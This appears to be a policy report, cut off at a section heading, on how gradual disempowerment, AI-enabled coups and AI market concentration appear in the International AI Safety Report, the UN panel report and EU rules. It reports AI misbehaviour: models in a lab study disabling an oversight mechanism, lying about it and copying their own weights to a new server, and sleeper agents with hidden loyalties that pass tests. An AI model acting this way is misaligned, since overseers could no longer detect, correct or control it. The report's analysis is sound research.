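# How far gradual disempowerment, AI-enabled coups and market concentration have entered official AI risk lists

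## Three risks from research reports, and what it takes to be on a list

An AI risk list is a document in which a scientific panel, a public authority or an AI company sets out the severe harms that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. Some lists only inform readers, while others require a company to test its models for a named danger or to hold a model back until it has added safeguards. Most entries describe something testers can look for in a single model, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many lists also include loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems.

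Two 2025 research reports described dangers that fit this format badly. One is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and judgement, without any sudden takeover. The other is the AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group seizes power by using advanced AI in place of the people whose cooperation a coup used to need. Market concentration, where a few firms supply most AI models, chips or cloud computing, is an older worry that overlaps with both.

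A structural risk arises from interactions among many actors and institutions rather than from a single accident or misuse. Gradual disempowerment and market concentration fit this definition well. AI-enabled coups fit it only partly, because particular people carry out a coup, even though the way armies, ministries and companies adopt AI creates the opportunity. Power concentration is the broader term for a few people or organizations gaining political, military or economic control, and an AI-enabled coup is its sudden form.

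### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) set out the argument in January 2025. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presented it later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why institutions serve people at all. AI researchers call a system "aligned" when it does what people want, and the paper applies the word to economies, cultures and states, which it considers roughly aligned. They stay that way partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues hold that this dependence matters more than deliberate control, and that it is easy to miss because no society has yet existed without it. A later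 forum post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, summarises the argument by saying that civilisation suits humans mostly because humans are useful to it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and for over a century around 60% of GDP has gone to workers. A shopper can buy coffee because thousands of people find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and because someone finds the shopper's own work worth paying for. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to harder ones. With a calculator, for example, someone still has to know what to calculate, but AI might take over that judgement too.

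Companies would then have strong reasons to hand work over to AI. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose to competitors that don't. Copying a trained model is also faster than training another accountant, which takes years. Employers pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but nothing comparable for software. Workers and firms may even stop investing in a skill once they expect a machine to acquire it, which speeds up the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their say over where resources go. In absolute disempowerment, the harsher outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become hard to afford.

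The paper's argument about culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Ideas and practices compete to spread, and until now they all needed human hosts. A belief that ruined its holders tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited the damage. AI systems remove that limit because they can write, pass on and consume cultural material themselves. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues regard the harm as small, but use the case to show a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

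States need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law as officials. Each need gives citizens some leverage. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their taxpayers and tend to listen to them less, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Rulers know that soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, a worry that automated forces would remove. Elections could continue throughout, and politicians would still sign the laws, while AI systems advised them on what to pass, drafted the text and interpreted it afterwards.

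Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that these systems will correct one another, as when a state regulates a market. Influence between institutions works in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, the economic problem eases, but citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. The incentive to replace people also operates in all three systems at once, so none is left unaffected to correct the others.

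This process could happen without a plot or an AI system that seeks power, even if each system did just what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that it could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's prospects and possibly extinction. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

### AI-enabled coups

In April 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They start from nearly the same premise as Kulveit and colleagues, that rulers need people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues examine what happens when institutions at large stop needing people, while Davidson and colleagues examine what one ambitious leader could do with the same change.

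The report concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Such systems do not exist yet, as the report states clearly. It describes three ways they would raise the risk.

The most direct is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. In the report's military example, generals buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power and rush them into service. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but leave it unclear which comes first. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. Strikes and civil disobedience also lose force when AI can do the strikers' jobs.

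Secret loyalties are harder to detect, because the AI system behaves normally and passes its tests while secretly serving someone. The head of an AI company might replace staff with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, until an army buys equipment that runs on one of them. No other human would need to know about the loyalty. In laboratory demonstrations, researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it.

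Exclusive access means a few people keep the strongest systems for themselves. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy ran as efficiently as a human brain. Anyone with sole use of these copies could design new weapons without engineers who might alert the press, or hack robots the army already uses. A fraction of the armed forces might be enough to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. Exclusive access also helps with the other two routes, because it provides the expertise to hide an AI system's loyalty or judge where loyal systems would be most useful.

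*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use models internally, describes a similar scenario in which an executive and a small circle of trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the company's next model and begin to pursue their own aims.

The Forethought report does not assume a single leading AI project, a particular political system, or success in making AI follow human intentions, though it rates the risk as much higher if one project is far ahead. It is also more hopeful than *Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson and his co-authors think countermeasures could make the risk very low if work starts early. They want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help with coups. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person directs enough of it to take over the state.

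### Market concentration

A market is concentrated when a few sellers account for most of the supply. AI depends on several markets, including those for specialised chips, the cloud data centres that house them, and the models that developers train there. A firm may dominate one of these markets and face many rivals in another, so concentration has to be measured separately for each. The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest few sellers. Economists also use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the percentage shares. Ten firms with 10% each give an index of 1,000. Four firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Competition authorities use such measures when they judge mergers. The possible harms of concentration include high prices, the failure of a supplier on which everyone relies, and political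 influence. The cost of building AI encourages concentration. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint that has not been peer reviewed, links AI's training and computing needs to greater concentration of capital. Market concentration is not itself a seizure of power, but it reduces the number of people who could attempt one, and Forethought notes that a small number of organisations already carry out all frontier development.

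### What sets the three apart

An investigator could ask who ordered a coup. The coup may take days, and a laboratory can examine a model for some of the properties that would help carry it out, such as a hidden loyalty or skill at cyberattack. Market concentration usually has no culprit, but an authority can measure it from year to year and argue about where the limit should be.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts catastrophic risks by their features, classes gradual disempowerment, or gradual loss of control, as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. It also places much of the remedy after development, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs, which an AI company has little control over.

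Disempowerment is also hard to measure. Automation is fairly easy to count, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a rise in automation does not establish permanent disempowerment. That would require evidence that people had lost meaningful influence and had no realistic way to regain it. The paper represents human influence as a value between 0 and 1, but notes that a single value does not show how influence is spread among people. Choosing which kinds of influence to count also requires a value judgement. Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of popular content that humans produce, but they list the critical thresholds as an open research question. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's real conversations with AI, treats the kind described by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and more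 structural than the kind it examines.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The most detailed criticism is in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough forum notes that drew replies from the paper's authors. Its economic objection is that people would lose their wages but keep their property. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among endlessly copied workers would drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest. On this view, the likely result is severe inequality among humans, with some of them still firmly in charge.

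One of the paper's authors replied that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, so the plan relies more on the state just as citizens are losing influence over it. Money can also flow in someone's name without that person having a say in it, as when Britain's tax office collects revenue for the King. Another reply was that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argued from history in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings went from absolute power to a ceremonial role. A commenter under the forum notes objected that kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, which looks more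 like a violent takeover than a slow drift. The ownership objection weakens the claim that everyone would end up poor, but it is less convincing on influence, because the owners would need a state that continued to honour their claims.

The critic's larger point is that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have little reason to compete until they had lost everything. If their AI systems were aligned, they would have truthful advisers to warn them, and they are few enough to strike a deal. The critic accepts that the rest of the population might lose out, but calls that power concentration. In the notes, the critic guesses that cases where all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend.

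Much of the disagreement is about whose wishes an aligned system follows. The paper's side replied that a government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, and that the people nominally in charge of large institutions often serve them more than direct them. Leaders with such systems could end up approving decisions they didn't make. The paper's side also replied that some leaders would knowingly accept losing control in return for a century of wealth and power before the AI takes over.

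If the critic is right, a risk list needs no separate entry for gradual disempowerment, because entries for misaligned AI and power concentration would cover it. But the critic also grants that elites might let markets and cultural change run their course while everyone else loses influence, without anyone trying to take power illegitimately. An entry that mentioned only coups would omit this case.

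The notes suggest waiting, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might leave no second chance. The paper describes competition between AI developers as an early form of the process, one that people can already observe and have not stopped. It also warns that the process could damage the means by which societies correct mistakes. The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, given how selfish and incompetent human decision-makers can be. Evidence will not settle that question, because people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether good outcomes matter more than self-government.

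In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the gradual scenarios are too deterministic. He says they contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and that they show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people would interpret what was happening to them, organise, and fight over it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but mainly to argue that competition will displace those who resist. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline less believable, but he also expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause major conflict.

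In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) challenge the premise that people stop taking part once machines can do the work. They argue that participation is the point of some activities, such as learning, and that in others the goal takes shape through human participation. This may well keep people busy, but it may not keep them influential. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some respects livelier than ever but remain marginal in the states around them.

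### Objections to the coup report

An obvious reason to doubt the coup report is that its scenarios require a lot to happen first. AI must surpass top experts, and for two of the three routes, armies or governments must also deploy it widely. Forethought acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, but says many researchers and industry leaders think five or ten years is plausible. Davidson puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to the episode description of Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. There is no record of past AI-enabled coups to check that estimate against.

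In the forum exchange under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author argued that AI loyal to the president would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and that both the American state and its citizens would fight it. That argument relies on institutions being stronger than the people at the top, whereas the report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson and his co-authors relies on a person at the top being able to capture the institution. Davidson and his co-authors agree that AI systems will face pressure to obey the law, but they argue that leaders who push hard enough may still get their way, especially if they are willing to bend norms. In one example, a popular president replaces staff across the executive branch with loyal AI systems despite media outcry and resignations by officials, and the courts, under pressure from the president, allow it.

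The remedies have weak points too. The report admits that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of them, but replies that no one person can cancel outside oversight or technically enforced terms of service. AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) also covers the downsides of AI that is loyal to the law. One fairly plain downside is that such AI gives little protection where the leader can rewrite the law.

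### Three kinds of list

Whether these risks have "entered" a list depends on what the list does. Scientific assessments review the evidence. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write with the backing of many governments. An assessment can include a risk with thin evidence, as long as the experts acknowledge this. Inclusion doesn't require companies to do anything. Its effect is indirect, because officials who draft rules and bodies that fund research read these assessments.

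Regulatory lists appear in laws and their accompanying codes and guidance. An entry may require companies to assess a risk, reduce it and keep records, and an authority may be able to fine those that do not. Such a duty must be worded so that a company can tell whether it has complied. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" narrowly, for a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Kulveit and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for risks that arise from how social systems work. A danger can therefore be systemic in their sense and fall outside the Act.

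Developer frameworks are policies in which AI companies state which severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a limit. The limit is usually a capability threshold, a preset level of ability at which the company requires safeguards. Of the different types of list, these frameworks have the most immediate effect, because an entry can delay a product. They are also the easiest to change, because each company can revise its own framework. They overlap with regulation, since some laws now require large developers to publish a framework.

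### Four levels of uptake

This report places each case on a four-level scale so that such different documents can be compared. The scale is the report's own, and no regulator or company uses it.

1. **Discussed.** The document describes the risk and asks nothing of anyone. The International AI Safety Report treats disruption of the labour market in this way.
2. **Named as an example to consider.** The text mentions the risk among those a company or regulator might look at, without requiring an assessment of it. A recital of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the binding articles, names disruption of critical sectors among possible systemic risks.
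3. **Assessment required.** Companies have to examine the risk whether or not they think it likely. Harmful manipulation is a specified systemic risk under the EU Code of Practice, one of the four that every signatory of its safety chapter must assess.
4. **A limit that triggers required measures.** Reaching a stated point obliges the company to act. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's developer framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of biological and chemical capability needs safeguards before release.

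The level depends on what a text requires, not on how much space it gives a risk. Ten careful pages about a risk in a scientific assessment count as level 1, while a single binding sentence can reach level 3. The same document can place market concentration and coups at different levels, and a risk it leaves out gets no level. If a text names only a related danger, such as loss of control, the level depends on whether its definition of that danger includes a slow and voluntary handover, and the documents differ on this.

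## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. The resulting International AI Safety Report is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025. An update on capabilities and their implications for risk, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out in October 2025. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026.

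Because the series is a scientific assessment, it cannot raise any risk above level 1. Its editions differ, however, in how much space each risk gets and which heading it appears under.

### Who writes it and who sets its scope

Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, run the report's secretariat. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated an Expert Advisory Panel. The countries include China but not the United States. The panel gives technical feedback only. Senior academics, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, also comment on drafts. The writers have full discretion over the content, so under these rules governments do not decide which risks the series covers, even though they commissioned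 it.

The writing group for 2026 includes Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who had already co-written Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, and Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had already co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The list of contributors does not show who wrote which section, but any gap in the coverage of these two newer risks is unlikely to be because the group didn't know the arguments.

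The second full edition is narrower in scope than the first. In his foreword, Bengio writes that after extensive consultation the team chose to focus on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The team links this focus to the governments' Bletchley declaration, which singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity as frontier concerns. The declaration also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, which the team leaves to other assessments, including that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

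The risk chapter of the 2026 report has eight sections in three groups. Four sections cover malicious use (criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons), and two cover malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control). The last two, on labour markets and human autonomy, come under "systemic risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. This is broader than the EU's legal definition. Gradual disempowerment would easily fit the report's definition, as would much of what people fear from market concentration, but neither has its own section.

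| Edition | Market concentration | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coups and power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Own section, 4.3.3, "Market concentration risks and single points of failure" | Eight months before the research paper; a sentence in 4.3.3 on one model influencing decisions in many organisations | Eleven months before the research report; a sentence in 4.3.3 on control by a few companies or governments |
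| January 2025 | Own section, 2.3.3, "Market concentration and single points of failure" | Same month as the research paper; source of the distinction between active and passive loss of control | Three months before the research report; a sentence in 2.3.3 on the power of large technology companies |
| February 2026 | No section; two paragraphs and a chart in 3.1, "Technical and institutional challenges" | No section; a footnote in 2.2.2, "Loss of control", a glossary entry, and four sentences in 2.3.2, "Risks to human autonomy" | No section; the phrase "concentration of power" in a foreword |

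The 2026 edition drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it is the only edition that could have discussed both research reports.

### Market concentration loses its section

The 2024 interim report treats market concentration as a question of power as well as reliability. It warns that general-purpose AI could centralise decisions in a few companies more than ever before, and that a few companies or governments might deliberately use AI for manipulation, persuasion and control. On reliability, it points out that an attack on one widely used AI service could disrupt public infrastructure that relies on it.

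The 2025 edition kept the section. It attributed market concentration to high barriers to entry, since a leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, skilled labour and data. Firms that pull ahead also gain advantages that help them stay ahead. According to the report, this can give a small number of large technology companies a lot of power over how AI develops and who uses it. The report added that the expert consensus on high concentration had not changed since the interim report, and that there was little research on how to predict or prevent single points of failure.

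Only the single points of failure remain in the 2026 report, where they appear in the risk management chapter as one of ten challenges for policymakers. Bengio and colleagues explain that a few models now support services in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to every service built on the same model. Separately developed models may also share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. The accompanying chart shows that 64.5% of notable models developed in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. It counts models by country, so it does not show how many firms share the market.

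The report has also changed how it uses the cost of building models. The 2025 edition cited high costs as one reason so few firms compete, while the 2026 edition cites them as one reason independent researchers cannot repeat and check the firms' work. Bengio and colleagues report that training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the growth continued.

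Neither Bengio's foreword nor the statement of scope gives a specific reason for dropping market concentration. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics outside the narrower scope, but does not mention market concentration. The narrower scope may still be the reason, because concentration comes more from costs and business strategy than from what a new model can do. The topic was also fairly settled by 2025, and the team wanted to work on questions that remain particularly uncertain.

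That explanation is hard to reconcile with the glossary, which defines systemic risks as arising from changes in behaviour, organisations and society "rather than directly from AI capabilities". A rule that admits only risks from the frontier of capabilities would seem to exclude the whole category. Labour market disruption stayed in, although it too depends heavily on how firms and governments act.

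Market concentration was at level 1 in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The basis for that level is narrower in 2026, because that year's report mostly discusses many services failing together and barely discusses who holds power.

### Active and passive loss of control

The 2026 glossary defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The main text adds that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts take seriously the possibility that such a scenario could lead to humanity's marginalisation or extinction.

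In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues limit the section to active loss of control, citing the 2025 edition for the term. Without that footnote, the definition might also cover a slow handover. In active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, human control erodes because people adopt AI so widely and rely on it so heavily for decisions and other important functions. The passive kind is close to gradual disempowerment.

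The report still distinguishes active from passive loss of control, but it has about eight pages on the active kind and covers the passive kind only in the footnote, a glossary entry, and a pointer to the section on human autonomy. According to the footnote, that section "partly" covers similar scenarios.

Active loss of control is easier to write about because researchers can test a model for each of the capabilities involved. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for it. An AI system must have capabilities that could undermine control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere it can do harm. They list seven relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and copying itself to new machines. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements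 about it. A model in the same study copied what it took to be its own code and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to a new server.

Passive loss of control requires none of the seven, so laboratory tests of a model that contributed to it might find nothing wrong.

The third condition, deployment, does involve some of the forces that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bengio and colleagues note that economic incentives, strategic pressure and the hope of a lasting advantage influence where organisations use AI, and may lead them to cut back on safeguards. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats such competition as the main cause of harm, whereas in the 2026 edition it matters because it could give a misaligned system access to a power grid or a financial network.

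The imbalance probably has more to do with the laboratory results available on active loss of control than with uncertainty. The report is meant to synthesise existing research, and few data exist on societies losing influence to AI. But uncertainty alone doesn't keep a risk out. The report states that evidence for some of the risks it covers rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis, and it includes commissioned forecasts and OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

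### What the section on human autonomy covers

The footnote refers to a section on individuals, where Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule with two parts. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not result from manipulation. Agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on those values and motives. Both depend on competence, the ability to understand, plan and regulate oneself.

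Much of the evidence concerns skills. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. Another study, of 666 people, linked heavier use of AI tools to lower scores on a self-assessment of critical thinking, but it does not show that AI caused the difference.

Over-reliance is a related problem. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. Another study found that writing with a chatbot moved people's own opinions towards those the model suggested.

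The section also covers AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for emotional contact. Some have tens of millions of users. Some studies associate heavy use with loneliness and less contact with other people, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or make no measurable difference. Data from OpenAI suggest that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The report treats all of this as early evidence and notes that researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems.

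These harms are real but differ from a society's loss of influence. A worker could keep every skill, distrust every chatbot and have plenty of friends, and still lose bargaining power because an employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. But people who lean on AI for daily decisions could still earn wages, vote and strike, so governments would have to take them seriously. As remedies, Bengio and colleagues mention lessons in AI literacy and "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff trust AI too much, but neither would restore lost bargaining power or political leverage.

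The section moves from individuals to society in four sentences near the end, in a discussion of gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report an argument that people with weaker decision-making skills would be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, which could make institutions less accountable over time. They add that small losses of autonomy might build up across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. They cite *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* for this claim, a philosophy paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who is also in the report's writing group. They call these possibilities highly speculative and say methods to detect or measure them are lacking.

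This is the closest the section comes to gradual disempowerment, although the harm here starts when people's abilities decline rather than when institutions stop needing people.

The labour market section contains the missing economic step. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists think wages and employment could fall sharply if AI outperformed people at nearly all tasks, and they note that income may shift from workers to the owners of capital. They discuss the effects on inequality and on workers' need for new skills. They do not consider what would happen to the political influence of people whose work nobody needs, the question that connects the parts of Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

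The glossary defines "collective autonomy" as a group's capacity to form and act on shared goals, with meaningful options to influence its circumstances. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes something close to the loss of that capacity, yet neither "collective autonomy" nor "disempowerment" appears in the section on human autonomy. The word "disempowerment" does appear in the reference list, in the title of a paper by L. Dung that the writers cite among works that consider human extinction plausible.

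Gradual disempowerment therefore barely reaches level 1 in the 2026 edition, which uses other names for it. It also reaches level 1 in the 2025 edition, because that edition introduced the distinction between active and passive loss of control.

### AI-enabled coups

The definition of loss of control excludes AI-enabled coups because it requires AI to operate outside anyone's control. After a successful coup, somebody is in control, and the AI may be doing what that person wants.

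Bengio and colleagues consider that a person might direct an AI system to undermine human control. They suggest that this person could act out of malice, a belief that less human control would be good, or an emotional attachment to an AI system that leads them to remove its restrictions. These motives differ from that of a president or company head who wants control for themselves.

A coup would fit most naturally under malicious use, which covers deliberate harm. The four sections under that heading are mostly about scams, propaganda, hacking and weapons. They cover abilities that plotters would want, especially cyberattack and persuasion, but the most worrying people in the coup report already hold office or run an AI company and have lawful access to the strongest systems.

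The 2026 edition includes other parts of the argument elsewhere. Its glossary entry for "tampering" includes hidden code that gives someone unauthorised control of an AI system, which resembles the secret loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors describe. Citing *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Bengio and colleagues also observe that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. They conclude only that outside scrutiny becomes harder when researchers cannot access the best systems, and in this passage they leave out the source's scenario of a self-serving executive. In the section on societal resilience, they mention that AI that helps a government analyse large amounts of data could also enable surveillance and social control.

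India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in his foreword that the edition reviews wider impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power". The risk chapter has a section on each of the first two but none on concentration of power.

AI-enabled coups therefore get no level in the 2026 edition. Power concentration in the broader sense was at level 1 in 2024 and 2025 because those editions had sections on market concentration. It stays at level 1 in 2026 only because of passing remarks, such as the one on surveillance.

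## The UN scientific panel's 2026 report on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Panel released its first publication, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July 2026 and plans a comprehensive report for 2027.

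The Panel summarises existing research and may not recommend policies, so its report cannot go above level 1. But the report gives concentration much more prominence than the 2026 International AI Safety Report does. Ressa presented the findings to reporters in three short points, the second of which was that "the power is concentrating", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

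### Shares of chips, computing and models

The strongest evidence is in a section on who builds the most advanced models. The Panel cites a 2025 OECD paper on competition in AI infrastructure for the supply chain. It takes the model counts from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly statistical report, and the computing shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a workshop paper by Pilz and colleagues.

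| Measure | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, used to make the most advanced chips | ASML, 80% or more of the world market |
| Production of leading-edge chips | TSMC, 80% or more |
| Design of AI chips | NVIDIA, 80% or more |
| High-bandwidth memory, cloud services, and paid access to models for software developers | Largest three firms in each market, over 60% |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | United States 75%, China 15%, all other countries 10% |
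| Notable AI models, 2025 | United States 59, China 35, all other countries 13 |
| Notable AI models from private companies, 2025 | 91% |

By itself, a firm with 80% of a market adds 6,400 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which has a maximum of 10,000. The first three markets in the table are therefore close to monopolies.

The computing shares need more careful reading because they cover only the largest known clusters and count each one by its location, which may not be where its owner is based. In the caption to a chart of company spending, the Panel goes beyond this data by writing that the United States hosts close to 75% of "global" AI computing capacity. Counting smaller and undisclosed clusters could change that number.

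The Panel also describes possible economic effects of concentration. Dominant firms can charge high prices, which companies outside the AI industry also pay. If income moves from workers to the owners of capital in a few countries, governments that rely on taxing wages may lose revenue. Market concentration is clearly at level 1 in the Panel's report. The Panel gives figures for several markets, whereas the 2026 International AI Safety Report has only a count of models by country.

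### From market share to political power

The same section has a short passage headed "Political power concentration". The Panel says that AI gives organisations reasons to collect and keep large amounts of data. It adds that, without strong privacy law, concentrated AI capacity raises concerns about democracy, human rights and regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. The passage cites a 2025 article in *Nature* on how computer-vision research supports surveillance and a 2022 report on privacy by the UN human rights office, but it gives no reference for regulatory capture.

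The Panel uses its strongest wording in the executive summary, where it warns that concentration of AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". The summary has no references, and the Panel does not define "authoritarian capture" or use the phrase again. The phrase could mean a government taking over AI companies, or a company's owners taking over a government.

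In the nearest passage in the body of the report, the Panel says that access to computing and data is concentrated in a few firms in very few countries, "creating a risk for authoritarianism". For that risk it cites an article on "technofascism" by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, a member of the Panel, and *Technofeudalism*, a book by the economist Yanis Varoufakis. Both works interpret where economic power is heading, without measuring how often such power turns into political control.

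In the chapter on human rights and democracy, the Panel calls power concentration one of three "foundational threats to democratic society". The other two are the fragmentation of shared reality and "epistemic erosion", a gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. The Panel cites the EU AI Act, a paper for a UN expert body on the right to development, and a Council of Europe guidance note on freedom of expression in support. Such texts can show that public bodies take a danger seriously, but not how likely it is. Most of the chapter is about persuasion and deepfakes, for which the Panel has experimental evidence.

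There is therefore good evidence about who holds the chips, but little about how holding them leads to political power. Power concentration still reaches level 1 because the Panel directly describes it as a danger to democracy.

### Military uses and coups

The words "disempowerment" and "coup" do not appear in the Panel's text. Its 386 references include neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups.

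For coups, part of the explanation is legal. The Panel quotes the resolution that created it, under which its activities "are limited to the non-military domain". That rules out much of what Davidson and his co-authors worry about, such as robot soldiers and hidden loyalties in military equipment. Because the Panel cannot discuss armed forces, it can hardly explain how someone might seize power without soldiers' consent.

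But other parts of the coup argument are civilian. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a commercial model or keep the strongest system for personal use, and the Panel's mandate would allow it to discuss either. The Panel comes close to discussing the second when it notes that private firms make the decisions about model access and the release of capabilities. A separate box describes how the AI company Anthropic and its partners limited access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking ability, to selected organisations. The Panel's concerns there are misuse by attackers and the uneven spread of capabilities between economies. It does not consider misuse by people with lawful access.

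At the launch briefing, Bengio said that if capabilities keep growing quickly, economic power, military power and influence over public opinion could together become "a tool of domination", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The report contains nothing as specific. AI-enabled coups get no level because the phrase "authoritarian capture" doesn't describe a sudden seizure of power or the use of AI to replace the people a plotter would need.

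### Snapshots of slow change

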